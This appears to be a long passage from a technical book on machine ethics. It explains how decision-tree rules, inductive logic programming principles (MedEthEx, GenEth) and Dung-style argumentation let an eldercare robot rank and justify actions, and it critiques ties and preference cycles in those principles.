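In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva define an adequate explanation as a set of premises that guarantees the tree's output, but would not if any premise were removed. They proved that a path can contain arbitrarily many more premises than such an explanation. In their experiments on public datasets, most trees had some paths with unnecessary premises. These results qualify the common view that small trees are self-explanatory.

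A simple procedure eliminates the surplus premises. It tries removing each premise in turn and checks every leaf that the tree can still reach with the remaining premises. If all those leaves return the same output, the premise stays out; otherwise the procedure restores it. No surplus is left after each premise has been tested once. The time required grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, so the procedure is practical even for large trees. The result can depend on the order in which the premises are tested, because one path may contain more than one adequate explanation.

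The second rule then reads "reminder not due ⇒ remind : keep commitments −1". It overlaps with the first rule, since a patient may have had a reminder earlier and not be due for another. The overlap is harmless because both rules give −1, and the rule set still returns the same output as the tree in every situation.

### Pruning

Quinlan's C4.5, the 1993 successor to his ID3, also shortens rules, but does so to reduce overfitting. A long path in the tree may rest on one or two examples that were unusual or wrongly scored. C4.5 therefore drops a premise when the shorter rule seems likely to make no more errors on new examples, even if that rule disagrees with the tree in some situations.

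C4.5 uses a pessimistic estimate of a rule's error rate, because counting errors on the training examples would make a rule look perfect if it covers only one example and classifies it correctly. If a rule covers N examples and misclassifies e of them, the estimate is the error rate p at which the probability of e or fewer errors would be 25%. For a rule that covers one example and classifies it correctly, 1 − p = 0.25, so the estimate is 75%. With two examples and no errors, (1 − p)² = 0.25, so the estimate is 50%.

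The rule "not reminded, reminder not due ⇒ remind : keep commitments −1" covers only B, so its estimated error is 75%. If we drop "reminder not due", the rule also covers the reminder moment, which it gets wrong, and the estimate rises to 87%. If we drop "not reminded" instead, the rule still covers only B and the estimate stays at 75%, so C4.5 would remove that premise. Without the remaining premise, the rule applies everywhere and is right about three of the four examples. Its estimated error falls to about 54%, so C4.5 would remove that premise too.

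This leaves a default, "⇒ remind : keep commitments −1". The rule for the reminder moment keeps both of its premises, since removing either would raise its error estimate from 75% to 87% or more. Pruning thus produces a default and an exception, although it does not search for this structure. Four examples are far too few to make these percentages reliable.

After pruning, several rules can match the same situation and give different outputs, and some situations may match no rule. C4.5 therefore orders the rules, uses the first one that matches, and gives a default output if none does. The ordered rules work much like defeasible rules with priorities, except that the priorities come from estimated error rather than specificity or ethical weight.

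Statistical pruning is risky for an eldercare robot because it can discard rare examples, which may be the ones the ethicist cared about most. If only one example out of hundreds describes a patient who lies motionless and has ignored a warning, C4.5 may treat it as noise. An ethicist who scores situations with care makes fewer random errors than a sensor does, so pruning has less noise to remove and is more likely to discard a sound judgment. Removing surplus premises doesn't carry this risk, because it never changes an output.

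### Learning defaults and exceptions directly

Other algorithms learn rules without building a decision tree. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta introduced one of these, FOLD, in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017). It learns a general rule, then the exceptions to it and, if necessary, the exceptions to those exceptions.

Suppose FOLD has to learn from the same four examples when reminding the patient scores +1 on keeping commitments. The reminder moment is the only positive example, and B, C and D are negative.

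FOLD begins with a rule that applies everywhere and adds premises that are true of the positive example. "Reminder due" qualifies, and it excludes B. C and D remain as mistakes, since a reminder is due there as well, and no other perception is true in the reminder moment. FOLD now exchanges the roles of the examples. It treats C and D as positive and the reminder moment as negative, and looks for what C and D have in common. "Reminded" fits (so does "refused"), and it becomes the condition of an exception:

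- reminder due, unless abnormal ⇒ remind : keep commitments +1
- reminded ⇒ abnormal

"Abnormal" here means only that the default does not apply. In plain English, the two rules mean that reminding the patient keeps a commitment when a reminder is due, unless the robot has already given it. FOLD puts the main reason in the main rule, whereas ID3, which reached the same scores, tested "reminded" first and split the reason across three paths.

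The "unless" condition in a FOLD rule is satisfied whenever the program cannot show that the case is abnormal. This suits a robot that already treats everything it has not perceived as false, but a missed perception can prevent an exception from applying. For example, if the robot loses its record of an earlier reminder, the default applies again and the patient hears the same reminder twice.

In *FOLD-R++* (2022), Wang and Gupta extended the approach to large datasets that mix numbers and categories, and reported accuracy competitive with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees and is much harder to read. FOLD-R++ separates only two classes, but a duty can take up to five values, so a designer would have to train it once for each value or use FOLD-RM, a related algorithm for several classes.

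FOLD learns exceptions directly, but it can still learn the wrong one from a bad training set. In the example, "reminded" and "refused" were tied as candidates for the exception, and FOLD has no better basis than ID3 for choosing between them. If it chose "refused", the exception would apply only after a refusal, and a second reminder would score +1 as long as the patient had not answered. In the 2019 version, "remind" includes fetching the medication and bringing it to the patient, so the robot would have a reason to keep bringing the tablets until the patient answered.

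### Faithful rules and mistaken trees

The share of situations in which extracted rules return the same output as the tree is called their fidelity. Path rules have a fidelity of 100%, as do copied rules and rules without surplus premises, while pruned rules may fall below that. Fidelity is different from accuracy, which is agreement with the right answer, or at least with the ethicist's answer, in situations outside the training set. The tree that gives warning a +1 whenever a reminder is due yields a perfectly faithful rule:

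- reminder due ⇒ warn : avoid harm +1

The rule is wrong because the tree is wrong, but extracting it was still useful, since an ethicist who reads this one line will probably object to it at once. The same mistake is much harder to notice in a matrix of 42 numbers, or in 512 copied rules that each contain nine other perceptions. When someone has to approve a set of scores, I think making such mistakes easier to notice is the best argument for path rules, ahead of their value in explaining single decisions.

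 The ethicist can check the general claim before the robot ever acts on it.

The tree's accuracy is harder to establish. The usual method is to hold back some of the ethicist's examples from training and count how often the tree reproduces their scores. Liao and colleagues report no such test in their 2019 version, which is about representing the robot's knowledge, not measuring it.

A tree also returns an output for situations unlike any of its examples, and nothing marks that output as a guess. Suppose the ethicist had scored only B, C and D, and a separate tree learned each of the 42 duty values. Reminding scores −1 on keeping commitments in all three, so the tree for that value would be a single leaf that returns −1 for every situation. Now a reminder falls due for the first time. With the matrix on the slides, the robot gives the reminder. If the learned trees for avoiding harm test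 "refused", the combined output of all the trees is B's matrix, and the robot looks for a task. If they test "reminder due", the output is C's matrix, and the robot warns a patient who has not yet been told that it is time for the medicine.

Measuring how far a new situation is from the nearest example would not reliably catch such errors. The reminder moment differs from B in only one perception, yet that change alters all six values for keeping commitments. Counting the examples that support the leaf would not help either, since all three do.

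ID3 in its standard form predicts one label, so a designer can either train a tree for each duty value, as above, or treat each complete matrix as one label. The 2019 description, in which a single tree returns the values for every action, fits the second arrangement better but does not rule out the first. The two arrangements behave differently in new situations. With B, C and D as examples, separate trees give the right scores for A on the two values in the first table. Charging gets +2 because the battery is low, and warning gets 0 if the trees for harm test the refusal. A tree with whole matrices as labels can return only a matrix from its training examples. In A it would return either D's matrix, and the robot would warn a patient who has refused nothing, or B's, and the robot would look for a task while its battery ran down.

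New perceptions cause a related problem. Liao and colleagues allow the list of ten perceptions to grow as the robot becomes more sophisticated, and in situation D they add "battery abnormal". A tree trained on the original ten has no test for this perception, so its scores stay the same until the ethicist supplies examples that include it. Charging therefore scores +2 on staying ready in D, as it does in A, even though the robot has detected a fault in the battery it is about to charge.

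## How a learned principle ranks actions when duties conflict

The decision tree fills in an action matrix, but the matrix doesn't determine whether gaining two degrees of good justifies losing two degrees of readiness. Ross left that kind of weighing to judgment. The Andersons use a second learned component for it, the principle, which a program derives from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions.

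### From verdicts to clauses

Each case consists of two actions, their duty vectors and a verdict on which action is ethically preferable. In one case that Anderson and colleagues used to train MedEthEx, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm, −2 on doing good and +2 on respecting autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1 on the same duties.

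The ethicists judge that the health worker should accept the refusal. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives the differential (−4, −4, +3), which is a positive case. Swapping the two actions gives a negative case, (+4, +4, −3), for which the principle must not return "preferable".

A principle is a set of clauses, and each clause has one lower bound for every duty. Action a is preferable to action b if at least one clause satisfies all of these conditions:

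Δd₁ ≥ v₁, Δd₂ ≥ v₂, …, Δdₙ ≥ vₙ

Here Δd₁ is a's value for the first duty minus b's, and v₁ is the clause's lower bound for that difference. A clause covers a differential that meets all its bounds. A bound at the lowest possible value excludes nothing, so the clause in effect ignores that duty.

The program finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit the examples of a relation and exclude the counterexamples. In this case the relation is "ethically preferable to". Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the search as follows:

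1. Start with a single clause that has every bound at its lowest value, so that it covers all cases, positive and negative.
2. Raise the bounds in steps until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this leaves some positive cases uncovered, start another clause at the lowest bounds and raise them until it covers at least one of those cases and no negative ones.
4. Repeat until every positive case has a clause that covers it.

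The finished principle agrees with every training case by construction. It also covers many differentials that no ethicist has judged, because the program raises the bounds only as far as the negative cases require. Anderson and Anderson call its answers for those differentials provisional.

They also considered learning the principle with a decision tree. On their driving cases, the tree's rule covered fewer new examples than the clauses did and was harder to read. A designer can also trace each clause back to the cases it came from, so a robot could defend a choice by citing a similar case that ethicists had already settled.

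### Four cases in MedEthEx

MedEthEx compares accepting a patient's refusal with trying again on three duties: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. The possible values allow 18 combinations, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them:

| The patient refuses | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
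| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief from the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about the drug | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

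The numbers are differentials, with the worse action's values subtracted from the better one's. From these cases and their negatives, the program learned four clauses:

- autonomy ≥ +3
- non-maleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- non-maleficence ≥ +1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- beneficence ≥ +3 and autonomy ≥ −2

The worker should try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a great benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. Anderson and colleagues point out that this agrees with Ross's view that harm matters more than lost benefit, since any degree of harm is enough to call for another attempt, while a loss of benefit must be severe.

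The first clause covers the nine of the 18 combinations that involve a fully autonomous refusal, and the other three clauses cover another two, six and one, respectively. Four examples were enough partly because the dilemma is so regular, with the first clause settling half of the combinations in the same way.

The training cases rule out a weighted sum of the duties, which would be a simpler way to rank actions. Suppose the three duties have positive weights n, b and r. The antibiotic case requires 3r > 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2r, and doubling both sides gives 4n + 4b > 4r. Together they require 3r > 4r, which is impossible.

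However, this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 4 for non-maleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would give the same answers as the clauses in all 18 combinations. With the clauses, ethicists can use small whole numbers without first deciding how much more a fully autonomous refusal matters than a doubtful one.

### How GenEth finds the duties

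GenEth starts with no duties and builds its list from an ethicist's answers about cases. *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the tool by Anderson and Anderson, describes one such dialogue about a system that reminds patients to take medication. When a patient refuses, the system can either notify an overseer or not.

The ethicist first enters a case in which the patient will be harmed without the medicine, and judges that the system should notify. Failing to notify would allow harm, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, with values from −1 to +1. It then prompts the ethicist for a case with the opposite verdict.

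In the ethicist's second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and not notifying is the better action. Because not notifying lacks this benefit, GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. But the better action now satisfies the only duty in the case less well than notifying does, which GenEth does not allow. GenEth prompts the ethicist for something else that favours not notifying, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

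The third case involves a large benefit: debilitating symptoms would vanish if the patient took the medicine. The ethicist thinks the system should notify. With values limited to −1, 0 and +1, this case has the same numbers as the second but the opposite verdict. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by widening the range for benefit to run from −2 to +2. The resulting principle has three clauses:

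- avoid harm ≥ +1
- benefit ≥ +3
- avoid harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson report that these clauses give the same answers for this dilemma as the MedEthEx principle. They then add a case in which the patient does not respond at all. The potential benefit is small, as in the second case, but the ethicist wants the system to notify because silence may mean that something is wrong. Its numbers again match those of an earlier case with the opposite verdict. A wider range would not express the difference, so the ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction, which closely resembles the eldercare robot's duty to avoid non-interaction.

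An ethicist can also remove a contradiction by changing a verdict, but GenEth never requires this. An ethicist determined to keep every intuition could keep adding duties until the intuitions no longer conflicted. That is close to the rationalising the Andersons feared in Ross's theory, although GenEth records each new duty, so other ethicists can object to it.

### What six driving cases leave open

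The 2014 paper by Anderson and Anderson shows how the bounds rise case by case, using the question of whether an automatic system should take control of a car from its driver. The five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The system should leave the driver in control, and the two actions differ only in autonomy. The principle needs only one clause for this case, autonomy ≥ −1.

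In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The system should take control, which scores 2 better on staying in lane and 2 worse on autonomy. The existing clause ranks these actions in the wrong order, so GenEth adds "lane ≥ −1" to it and creates a second clause, "lane ≥ +1". The third case, a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, needs no change because the first clause already covers it.

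In the fourth case, the hay bale, taking control gives the better outcome for people in the car. GenEth adds a clause for preventing collisions. It also has to raise the harm bound in the first clause to −3, because that clause would otherwise favour leaving the driver in control as well.

Two more cases bring the principle to five clauses:

- lane ≥ +1
- collision ≥ +1
- harm ≥ +1
- speed limit ≥ +1 and harm ≥ −1
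- lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm all ≥ −1

"Harm" and "collision" refer to the duties to prevent them, so higher values are better. The fourth clause lets the system stop a speeding driver, but not one who is speeding to save a life.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything a driver might do. One gap appears when a driver is about to scrape an empty parked car at walking pace, with nobody at risk. Taking control scores +1 on preventing a collision and −1 on autonomy, and leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. Taking control is preferable under the second clause because it scores 2 points higher on preventing a collision. But leaving the driver in control is also preferable, under the fifth clause, which has no bound for collisions.

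The fifth clause even covers a differential of zero on every duty, so each action counts as preferable to itself. Anderson and Anderson had already addressed this problem for a single duty in *GENETH*, where they treated two actions with equal values as a negative case, since neither is preferable, and raised the bound from −1 to +1 to exclude it. The driving principle does not include that correction. With two actions, the result is a tie that a designer can notice and fix by adding another case. The eldercare robot must rank six actions, and the same problem can affect which one comes first.

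### The eldercare principle

The robot's principle has ten clauses, u1 to u10, each with a lower bound for each of the seven duties. In their 2018 version, Liao and colleagues name the clause behind every comparison that the winning action wins in situations A and B. These comparisons limit how high the bounds can be, because a clause's bound for a duty cannot exceed that duty's lowest value among the differentials the clause covers.

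| Clause | Comparisons reported in 2018 | Highest bounds consistent with them |
|---|---|---|
| u4 | B: seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, +2, 0, 0, 0) |
| u5 | A: charge over warn and notify; B: seek task over remind, engage, warn and notify | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| u9 | A: charge over remind, engage and seek task | (0, +3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0) |

The last column gives limits calculated from the matrices; the bounds in the clauses themselves may be lower. The calculation for A uses B's matrix with the three changes for a low battery.

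Under clause u4, an advantage of 2 on doing good can outweigh a disadvantage of 2 on staying ready, while under u9, an advantage of 3 on staying ready can outweigh a disadvantage of 2 on doing good. Clause u5 covers any action that is at least as good as the alternative on every duty, and it still applies if the action is one degree worse on staying ready.

u5 handles much of the routine ranking. In the reminder moment on the slides by Anderson and colleagues, u5 alone ranks reminding above engaging, warning and notifying. Reminding must also outrank charging, which is 2 better on readiness, and seeking a task, which is 2 better on doing good. Those two rankings require clauses that let a commitment outweigh the other duty.

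### Ranking the actions in situation C

In C, the patient has refused the medication and the battery is full. The principle ranks the actions in the order warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Each step compares two neighbours in that list:

| Comparison | Differential | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0) | u5 |
| Notify over seek task | (0, +1, +2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | A clause that accepts losses of 2 on both good and autonomy |
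| Seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, +2, 0, 0, 0) | u4 |
| Charge over engage | (0, +2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | u5 |
| Engage over remind | (+1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | u5 |

Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, which warning intrudes on less. Seeking a task ranks above charging for the same reason as in B. The refusal lowers both actions' harm scores by the same amount, so their differential is unchanged. Engaging the patient ranks above reminding because another reminder would score −1 on keeping commitments.

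Harm makes a difference only in the step that ranks notifying above seeking a task. Notifying scores 2 higher on avoiding harm and 1 higher on staying ready, but 2 lower on both doing good and respecting autonomy. A principle that treats a patient's right to refuse differently could reverse this ranking, and the robot would then look for another task.

The 2019 version by Liao and colleagues lists two clauses, u5 and u8, for ranking charging over engaging, but only u5 covers that differential. The mistake does not change the ranking, but in an explanation the robot would cite a reason that does not apply.

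Five comparisons between neighbouring actions in the ranking don't prove that warning is preferable to all the other actions, but three of the missing comparisons follow easily. Warning is at least as good as notifying on every duty, so the clause that ranks notifying above seeking a task also ranks warning above seeking a task. The same clause ranks warning above engaging and reminding, because the differentials between warning and each of those actions are at least as high on every duty as the differential between notifying and seeking a task.

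The preference for warning over charging does not follow in this way. Warning is 2 better on avoiding harm but 1 worse on both readiness and autonomy, and none of the neighbouring pairs involves the same trade-off. A sorting program that compares only some pairs may never compare these two actions. It relies on preference being transitive, which means that if a is preferable to b and b is preferable to c, then a is preferable to c.

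### A tie in situation A

The 2018 version reports charging as the only winning action in A, where the battery is low and the patient needs nothing, but by the printed numbers, charging and seeking a task are each preferable to the other. Charging is 3 better than seeking a task on readiness and 2 worse on doing good, a difference that u9 covers. The reverse comparison, with seeking a task 2 better on doing good and 3 worse on readiness, is covered by u4.

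Either the printed u4 contains an error or Liao and colleagues overlooked the tie. If u4's bound for readiness were −2, u4 would no longer cover this comparison, and charging would win in A. That would also make more sense in practice, because a robot with a low battery can't do much good for long. Seeking a task would still win in B, where it is only 2 worse on readiness.

The 2019 version treats a mutual preference as a tie, which is sensible but does not choose an action. A program might go through the list of actions and replace its current choice whenever the next one is preferable. Between charging and seeking a task, it would end with whichever came later in the list. Two robots with the same sensors, scores and principle could then behave differently because a programmer had listed the actions in a different order.

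### When preferences are not transitive

In both papers on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson describe the preference relation as transitive, and the 2018 version by Liao and colleagues makes the same claim for the robot's principle. The clauses do not guarantee it. Three actions that differ only in readiness, with values of 0, 1 and 2, are enough to show the problem:

- The action with 0 is preferable to the action with 1, because u5 tolerates a loss of one degree.
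- The action with 1 is preferable to the action with 2 for the same reason.
- The action with 0 is not preferable to the action with 2, because no clause accepts a loss of two degrees with no gain elsewhere.

The first two results are ties, because the higher value is also preferable to the lower one. They still look odd, since nobody would choose less readiness for nothing. The ties are also not transitive. The action with 1 ties with both of the others, but the action with 2 is strictly better than the action with 0. A program that compares only neighbouring pairs could therefore leave the worst of the three at the top.

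The driving principle has the same weakness. Its fifth clause allows a loss of one degree of autonomy but not two, so autonomy values of −1, 0 and +1 produce the same pattern. This does no harm there because the system only ever compares two actions.

A cycle is worse than a tie. Take three hypothetical actions with these duty vectors:

- a = (0, +1, +1, 0, 0, +1, −1)
- b = (0, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
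- c = (0, +1, −1, 0, 0, −1, +1)

Action a protects the patient from harm and respects her autonomy, but does nothing to get her moving. Action c gets her moving at some risk and against her wishes, and action b is in between. The differentials for a over b and for b over c are both (0, 0, +1, 0, 0, +1, −1), which u10 covers. By transitivity, a should be preferable to c.

The principle instead ranks c above a, because clause u1 covers the differential for c over a, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0, −2, +2), and no clause covers the reverse. Under the principle, gains in safety and autonomy outweigh one degree of immobility, but twice those gains do not outweigh two degrees. An ethicist might defend each verdict separately, since prolonged immobility can be dangerous in a way that a short spell is not, but together the verdicts leave no best action.

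The outcome of a sort can then depend entirely on the input order. Suppose the program again keeps its current choice until it meets a preferable one. If it receives the actions in the order a, b, c, it keeps a over b and then switches to c. It ends with a if the order is b, c, a, and with b if the order is c, a, b. Each action is chosen under one of these orders, and the output doesn't show that another order would have changed the result.

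These failures follow from the robot's clauses, but nobody has shown that its decision tree ever outputs vectors like a, b and c in one situation. In the eldercare matrices for B, C and D and the reminder moment, every action scores 0 on preventing immobility, so this particular cycle cannot occur there. Anyone with the tree could check all 1,024 situations by computer almost instantly, since six actions give 20 groups of three in each situation, or 20,480 in total. If the check found a cycle, the designers could ask ethicists about those actions and retrain the principle.

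### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles in 2014 with an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. Ethicists and the machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists'.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions, including the project's own ethicist. The questions came from four domains:

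- reminding patients to take medication;
- reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment;
- search and rescue;
- assisted driving.

The five ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The project's ethicist agreed every time. Two of the others disagreed on three questions each, another on four and the last on seven. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. All five agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

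Anderson and Anderson identify refusals of treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma, as the most contested domain, though they do not give the number of disagreements for each. They found clearer consensus in the other three domains and consider those better suited to autonomous machines. In later work from 2015, they likewise argued that machines should not act in areas where ethicists cannot agree.

About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The principle has to reproduce the project's verdicts on those, so agreement there shows that other ethicists share the verdicts, not that the principle generalises well. The remaining 11 questions, which account for 55 answers, test generalisation. Based on the published totals, agreement on these could be anywhere from 69%, if all 17 disagreements were on them, to 100%, if none were. Reporting the two groups separately would have made the test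 much more informative.

Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the score by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features involved. That is plausible, but such wording would also make the test easier. In a real home, nobody points those features out, and the robot must find them using its perceptions and decision tree.

Agreement among five ethicists is evidence that the principle reflects a shared professional opinion on these dilemmas. Whether shared opinion is a good enough basis for a robot's conduct is a separate dispute. The test compared only two actions at a time, so it could not have revealed a cycle among three, and it did not include the eldercare robot's ten-clause principle. The closest domain it covered, medication reminding, has no low battery, immobile patient or choice among six actions.

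## How arguments built from the rules select and explain an action

A program that sorts the six actions can pick a winner, but its output doesn't show why that action won or whether it tied with another. Liao and colleagues therefore represented the choice as a set of arguments that attack one another. The robot should perform the action whose argument survives these attacks, and the attacks that defeated the other arguments explain why it didn't choose another action. The 2018 and 2019 versions construct the arguments differently, but both evaluate them using Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation.

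### Dung's theory of argumentation

Dung's theory ignores the content of arguments and keeps only a list of which ones attack which. Three arguments about a patient's tablet show how much this list can settle:

- a: The tablet is due, so the robot should remind the patient.
- b: The pillbox is empty, so she has already taken the tablet and needs no reminder.
- c: A neighbour emptied the pillbox while cleaning, so the empty box proves nothing.

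Argument b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so we accept it and reject b. That removes the only objection to a, so we accept a as well. In Dung's terms, c defends a, because it attacks a's attacker.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. It is admissible if it also defends all its members, and complete if, in addition, it contains every argument that it defends. Dung used these notions to define several kinds of extension, which is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together:

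- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. To find it, accept every argument that has no attacker, add whatever those arguments defend, and continue until nothing changes. There is always exactly one, though it may be empty.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged without ceasing to be admissible. There is always at least one, and it too may be empty.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

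In the tablet example, {a, c} meets all three definitions. The definitions give different results when the attacks form a cycle. If we drop c and let a and b attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, while {a} and {b} are each preferred and stable. The Nixon diamond has the same structure. Its grounded extension corresponds to the cautious reasoner, who draws no conclusion, and its two stable extensions correspond to the bolder reasoners.

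The problem is worse when three arguments attack each other in a circle, so that a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Any two of them conflict, and no single one attacks its own attacker. So no stable extension exists, and the grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both empty.

### The 2018 construction

In the 2018 version, every action rule for the current situation is an argument. Situation B, where the robot has rejected the low-battery signal, has six such arguments. The robot can perform only one action at a time, so each argument attacks the other five. An attack succeeds only if the principle ranks the attacker's action at least as high as the target's, and only successful attacks are used to compute the extensions.

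Seeking a task outranks the other five actions in B, so all five attacks made by its argument succeed and all attacks on it fail. The grounded extension therefore contains only the argument for seeking a task, and it is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

The idea that an attack can fail came from earlier work on values. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) describes value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a value such as health or liberty, and an audience is a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds for an audience only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the target's, so two audiences can accept different arguments from the same set. The robot's principle serves as a single audience, but it compares whole duty vectors instead of single values, and it comes from cases that ethicists judged.

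Value-based argumentation also guarantees exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In a cycle that mixes values, at least one attack comes from an argument with a lower-ranked value and fails, because the ranking of values cannot itself be cyclic. The robot lacks this guarantee because its clauses can rank three actions in a cycle, and then every attack in the cycle succeeds.

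### Choosing a clause to cite

An explanation should name the clause that made one action preferable to another, but several clauses may cover the same differential. In situation A, where the battery is low, charging scores 4 higher on staying ready than engaging the patient does, and the two actions score the same on the other six duties. Clauses u5 and u9 both cover this differential.

The 2018 version cites the "most relevant clause", meaning the covering clause whose bounds have the smallest Euclidean distance from the differential. To calculate the distance, subtract each bound from the corresponding difference, square the results, add them and take the square root:

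- u5 = (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the distance is √(5²) = 5.
- u9 = (0, +3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), so the distance is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.

The robot therefore cites u9. This is the better reason, because a large gain in readiness explains charging more fully than the fact that charging is no worse in any respect.

The measure is less convincing when clauses ignore several duties. In situation C, where the patient has refused her medication, warning differs from charging by (0, −1, +2, 0, 0, −1, 0). Clauses u7 and u10 both cover this case and require an advantage of at least 1 on avoiding harm. Their distances are about 6.32 and 6.16, so the 2018 method would cite u10. The distances differ only because of the clauses' bounds for doing good and preventing immobility. These two duties therefore determine which reason the robot gives, even though warning and charging score equally on both. The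 2019 version drops the distance measure and cites u7.

Distance cannot break the tie between charging and seeking a task in A, because the definition compares only clauses that cover the same differential. Charging over seeking a task has a distance of 0 from u9, and seeking a task over charging has a distance of 1 from u4. The restriction is sensible. A distance of 0 means that charging only just satisfies u9, so letting the smaller distance win would favour the action with the thinner margin. Both attacks still succeed after the robot has chosen its clauses, and A has two stable extensions, one for each action.

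### The 2019 construction

The 2019 version uses assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument is a deduction from assumptions. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

In the action rule "warn ← v(warn)", the assumption is that the consequences of warning the patient are acceptable, and its contrary is ¬v(warn). A second kind of rule, the principle rule, turns a comparison between two actions into a reason to reject one of them:

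¬v(charge) ← u₇, v(warn)

In words, if we accept clause u7 and the consequences of warning, the consequences of charging are not acceptable.

The four actions that have rules in C form six pairs, and the principle strictly prefers one action in each pair, so Liao and colleagues list six principle rules. Together with the four action rules, they yield ten arguments:

| Argument | Assumes | Clause | Concludes | Attacks | Accepted |
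|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v(charge) | – | charge | – | no |
| 2 | v(warn) | – | warn | – | yes |
| 3 | v(notify) | – | notify | – | no |
| 4 | v(seek task) | – | seek task | – | no |
| 5 | v(warn) | u7 | ¬v(charge) | 1 | yes |
| 6 | v(notify) | u7 | ¬v(charge) | 1 | no |
| 7 | v(seek task) | u4 | ¬v(charge) | 1 | no |
| 8 | v(warn) | u5 | ¬v(notify) | 3, 6, 10 | yes |
| 9 | v(warn) | u7 | ¬v(seek task) | 4, 7 | yes |
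| 10 | v(notify) | u7 | ¬v(seek task) | 4, 7 | no |

No argument concludes ¬v(warn), so the four arguments that assume v(warn) have no attackers. Between them they attack the other six. The set {2, 5, 8, 9} is therefore the grounded extension and also the only preferred and stable one. Argument 2 is the only member that concludes an action, which is to warn the patient.

Arguments 6 and 7 show the advantage of treating each reason as a separate argument. One reason against charging is that seeking a task outranks it, but argument 9 attacks the assumption behind that reason, so the robot does not use it. The robot still rejects charging because argument 5 is undefeated. When asked why it did not charge, the robot can compare charging with the action it took, rather than with another action it rejected.

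Liao and colleagues reuse C's rules for situation D, where the battery is also low, but D needs one more argument. Charging and seeking a task tie in D for the same reason as in A, so the definition requires the extra rule "¬v(seek task) ← u₉, v(charge)". This rule doesn't change the outcome, because warning beats both charging and seeking a task.

### When the chosen action is the justified one

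Liao and colleagues call an action skeptically justified if its argument belongs to every extension, and credulously justified if its argument belongs to at least one extension but not all. In both versions, they claim that argumentation gives the same results as sorting. In the 2019 wording, an action can come first in a sorted list if and only if it is credulously justified, and an action is skeptically justified if it is the only one that can come first. They claim this for complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions.

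The proof has two halves. Suppose first that an action α is at the top of the list. If another action β has an argument against α, then α also has one against β, because α is at least as preferable. The argument for α and all of α's arguments against other actions therefore form a conflict-free set that counters every attack, so α is justified. For the second half, suppose an admissible set contains the argument for α. According to the paper, no other action can be strictly preferable to α, because such an action's argument would exclude α from the set. We can therefore put α at the top of a list.

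The result holds in C, where warning beats every other action. It also holds for a tie under stable or preferred extensions. In A, charging and seeking a task can each come first, and each has its own stable extension. But the grounded extension is empty, so it justifies neither action, although the robot will perform one of them. The claim about all four kinds of extension is therefore too broad. The 2019 version notes, in its treatment of the Nixon diamond, that grounded extensions are the exception.

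A strict cycle causes a more serious failure. Suppose the principle prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, as it does for the three hypothetical actions discussed earlier. The sorting program still returns one of them, but the framework has no stable extension and its grounded extension is empty, so the robot performs an action that no extension justifies. The first half of the proof fails because it assumes that the first action in the list beats or ties with every other action. In the list a, b, c, each action beats the next, but c beats a.

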